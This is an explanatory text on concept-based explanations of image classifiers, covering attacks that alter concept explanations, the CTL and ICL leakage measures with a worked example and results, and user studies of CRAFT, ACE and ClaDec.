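Small changes to a picture can alter its concept explanation without changing the predicted class. In their survey, Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on concept bottleneck models that remove a concept from the explanation, add one that isn't in the picture, or do both. A person who sees only the label and its explanation would have no reason to suspect an attack.

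These attacks target networks with a built-in concept layer. A separate probe is probably vulnerable too, but this is inferred from the fact that it computes its answer from activations that depend on the pixels. A simple check is to add slight noise, crop the picture or change its brightness, and count how often the concepts change while the label doesn't. This finds explanations that are fragile by accident but can't rule out deliberate manipulation, which matters most when whoever supplies the explanation benefits from a particular answer, such as a company defending its own classifier.

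### Leakage

A concept score can also be accurate and still mislead. In a concept bottleneck model, the final stage sees only the concept scores, so training rewards scores that carry extra information about the class. Suppose a picture belongs to the class if it shows concept 1 or concept 2, and the network gives concept 1 these scores:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Class | Score for concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
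| present | present or absent | yes | 0.9 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.4 |
| absent | absent | no | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score is always right about concept 1. But the difference between 0.4 and 0.1 reveals the class, so the final stage can ignore concept 2. If a user then replaces 0.4 with the true value, 0, the label may become wrong.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two measures of this extra information. Both use entropy $H$, the uncertainty about a quantity, and mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Let $s(q) = I(q, y)/H(y)$ be the share of the uncertainty about the class $y$ that a quantity $q$ removes. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the amount by which this share is larger for the predicted score $\hat c_i$ than for the true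 concept $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\big(0,\; s(\hat c_i) - s(c_i)\big)$$

Interconcept leakage (ICL) does the same for two concepts, using $r(q, q') = I(q, q')/\sqrt{H(q)\,H(q')}$ to measure how much two quantities reveal about each other:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; r(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big)$$

In the example, suppose each concept occurs independently in half of the pictures. The true value of concept 1 then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the class, and the score for concept 1 removes all of it, so the CTL is 0.62. If the score for concept 2 equals its true value, the ICL between the two concepts is 0.41.

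A model can be accurate despite severe leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on artificial pictures of three-dimensional shapes, both 100% accurate on concepts and on classes. When they replaced every concept score with the true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below what a final stage trained on the true concepts could reach. CTL and ICL scores distinguished the two models. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. All eight correlations were significant at the 5% level, even after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and four remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

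Leakage increased when training put little weight on the concepts, when the concept list was incomplete, and when the final stage was too simple for the task. There was almost no leakage in models that learned the concepts separately and passed on only a yes or no for each. Sinha and Zhang instead report that yes-or-no values leak more than graded ones, but a single yes or no can carry little extra information. Leakage was worst in models that represent each concept by a whole vector. On the bird pictures, removing up to 90% of the annotated concepts barely changed their accuracy, so something other than the named concepts must have carried most of the information.

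Leakage in this strict sense doesn't arise when an analyst uses probes to explain a network that is already trained. The network doesn't use the probes' outputs, so its training didn't push extra information into them, and changing an output doesn't change the network's label. But a probe's score can carry information about the class because the layer does, and an analyst who has concept labels could use CTL to measure that information.

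The problem can return when an analyst uses the scores to build a second model, such as a decision tree that imitates the network. A tree that can branch at 0.25 as well as at 0.5 would separate the scores 0.4 and 0.1 in the example. It might then agree with the network almost perfectly for reasons unrelated to the named concepts. Giving the tree only yes-or-no readings makes such agreement harder to achieve. If agreement then drops sharply, much of it depended on information in the graded scores beyond the concepts themselves.

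### Do people understand the classifier better?

An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help anyone. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT, their factorisation method, with a benchmark that originally involved 1,150 online participants. People study pictures together with the classifier's labels and an explanation, then predict its labels for new pictures. The three tasks are noticing a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learning how a classifier sorts leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart, and understanding the mistakes of a classifier that separates red foxes from kit foxes. The table gives the average share of correct predictions over three sessions.

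| Explanation shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts with heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

CRAFT helped people a great deal with huskies and wolves, where there was a bias to discover. With leaves, it beat SmoothGrad, the best heatmap method, by only about one percentage point. With foxes, people who saw CRAFT's concepts did worse than people who saw no explanation, and barely better than chance. Fel and colleagues say only that no method exceeded the baseline on this task. Explanations of two similar classes may show much the same features for both, as those for malamutes and huskies did, which gives people little help in telling the classes apart.

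In a separate experiment, 36 machine learning experts and 37 other volunteers looked for the odd one out among five image crops. Experts found it 70% of the time for CRAFT's concepts and 75% for its finer sub-concepts, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.18). The other volunteers found it 61% and 67% of the time, a difference (p = 0.043) that would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the two groups. This task measures whether the crops in a group belong together, so people could do well at it without learning anything about the classifier's decisions.

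Schneider and Vlachos asked 59 people to compare pictures of clothing with ClaDec's reconstructions from a late layer. Of these people, 49 said they didn't know what deep learning is. Each person described what the classifier had kept and lost in five pairs. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, 29% colour or grey tone, and 24% pattern or texture. The researchers judged 98% of the answers to be valid. However, the instructions had already mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, there was no comparison group, and participants didn't have to predict any labels. The study therefore supports the claim that untrained people can describe the reconstructions, but it didn't test whether they understood the classifier better afterwards.

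*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that tests of usefulness can also produce false findings if they lack a suitable control. For concept explanations, a control group could see explanations from an untrained network, or real explanations attached to the wrong pictures. If that group predicts the classifier's labels as well as people shown the correct explanations, any improvement didn't come from the content of the explanations.
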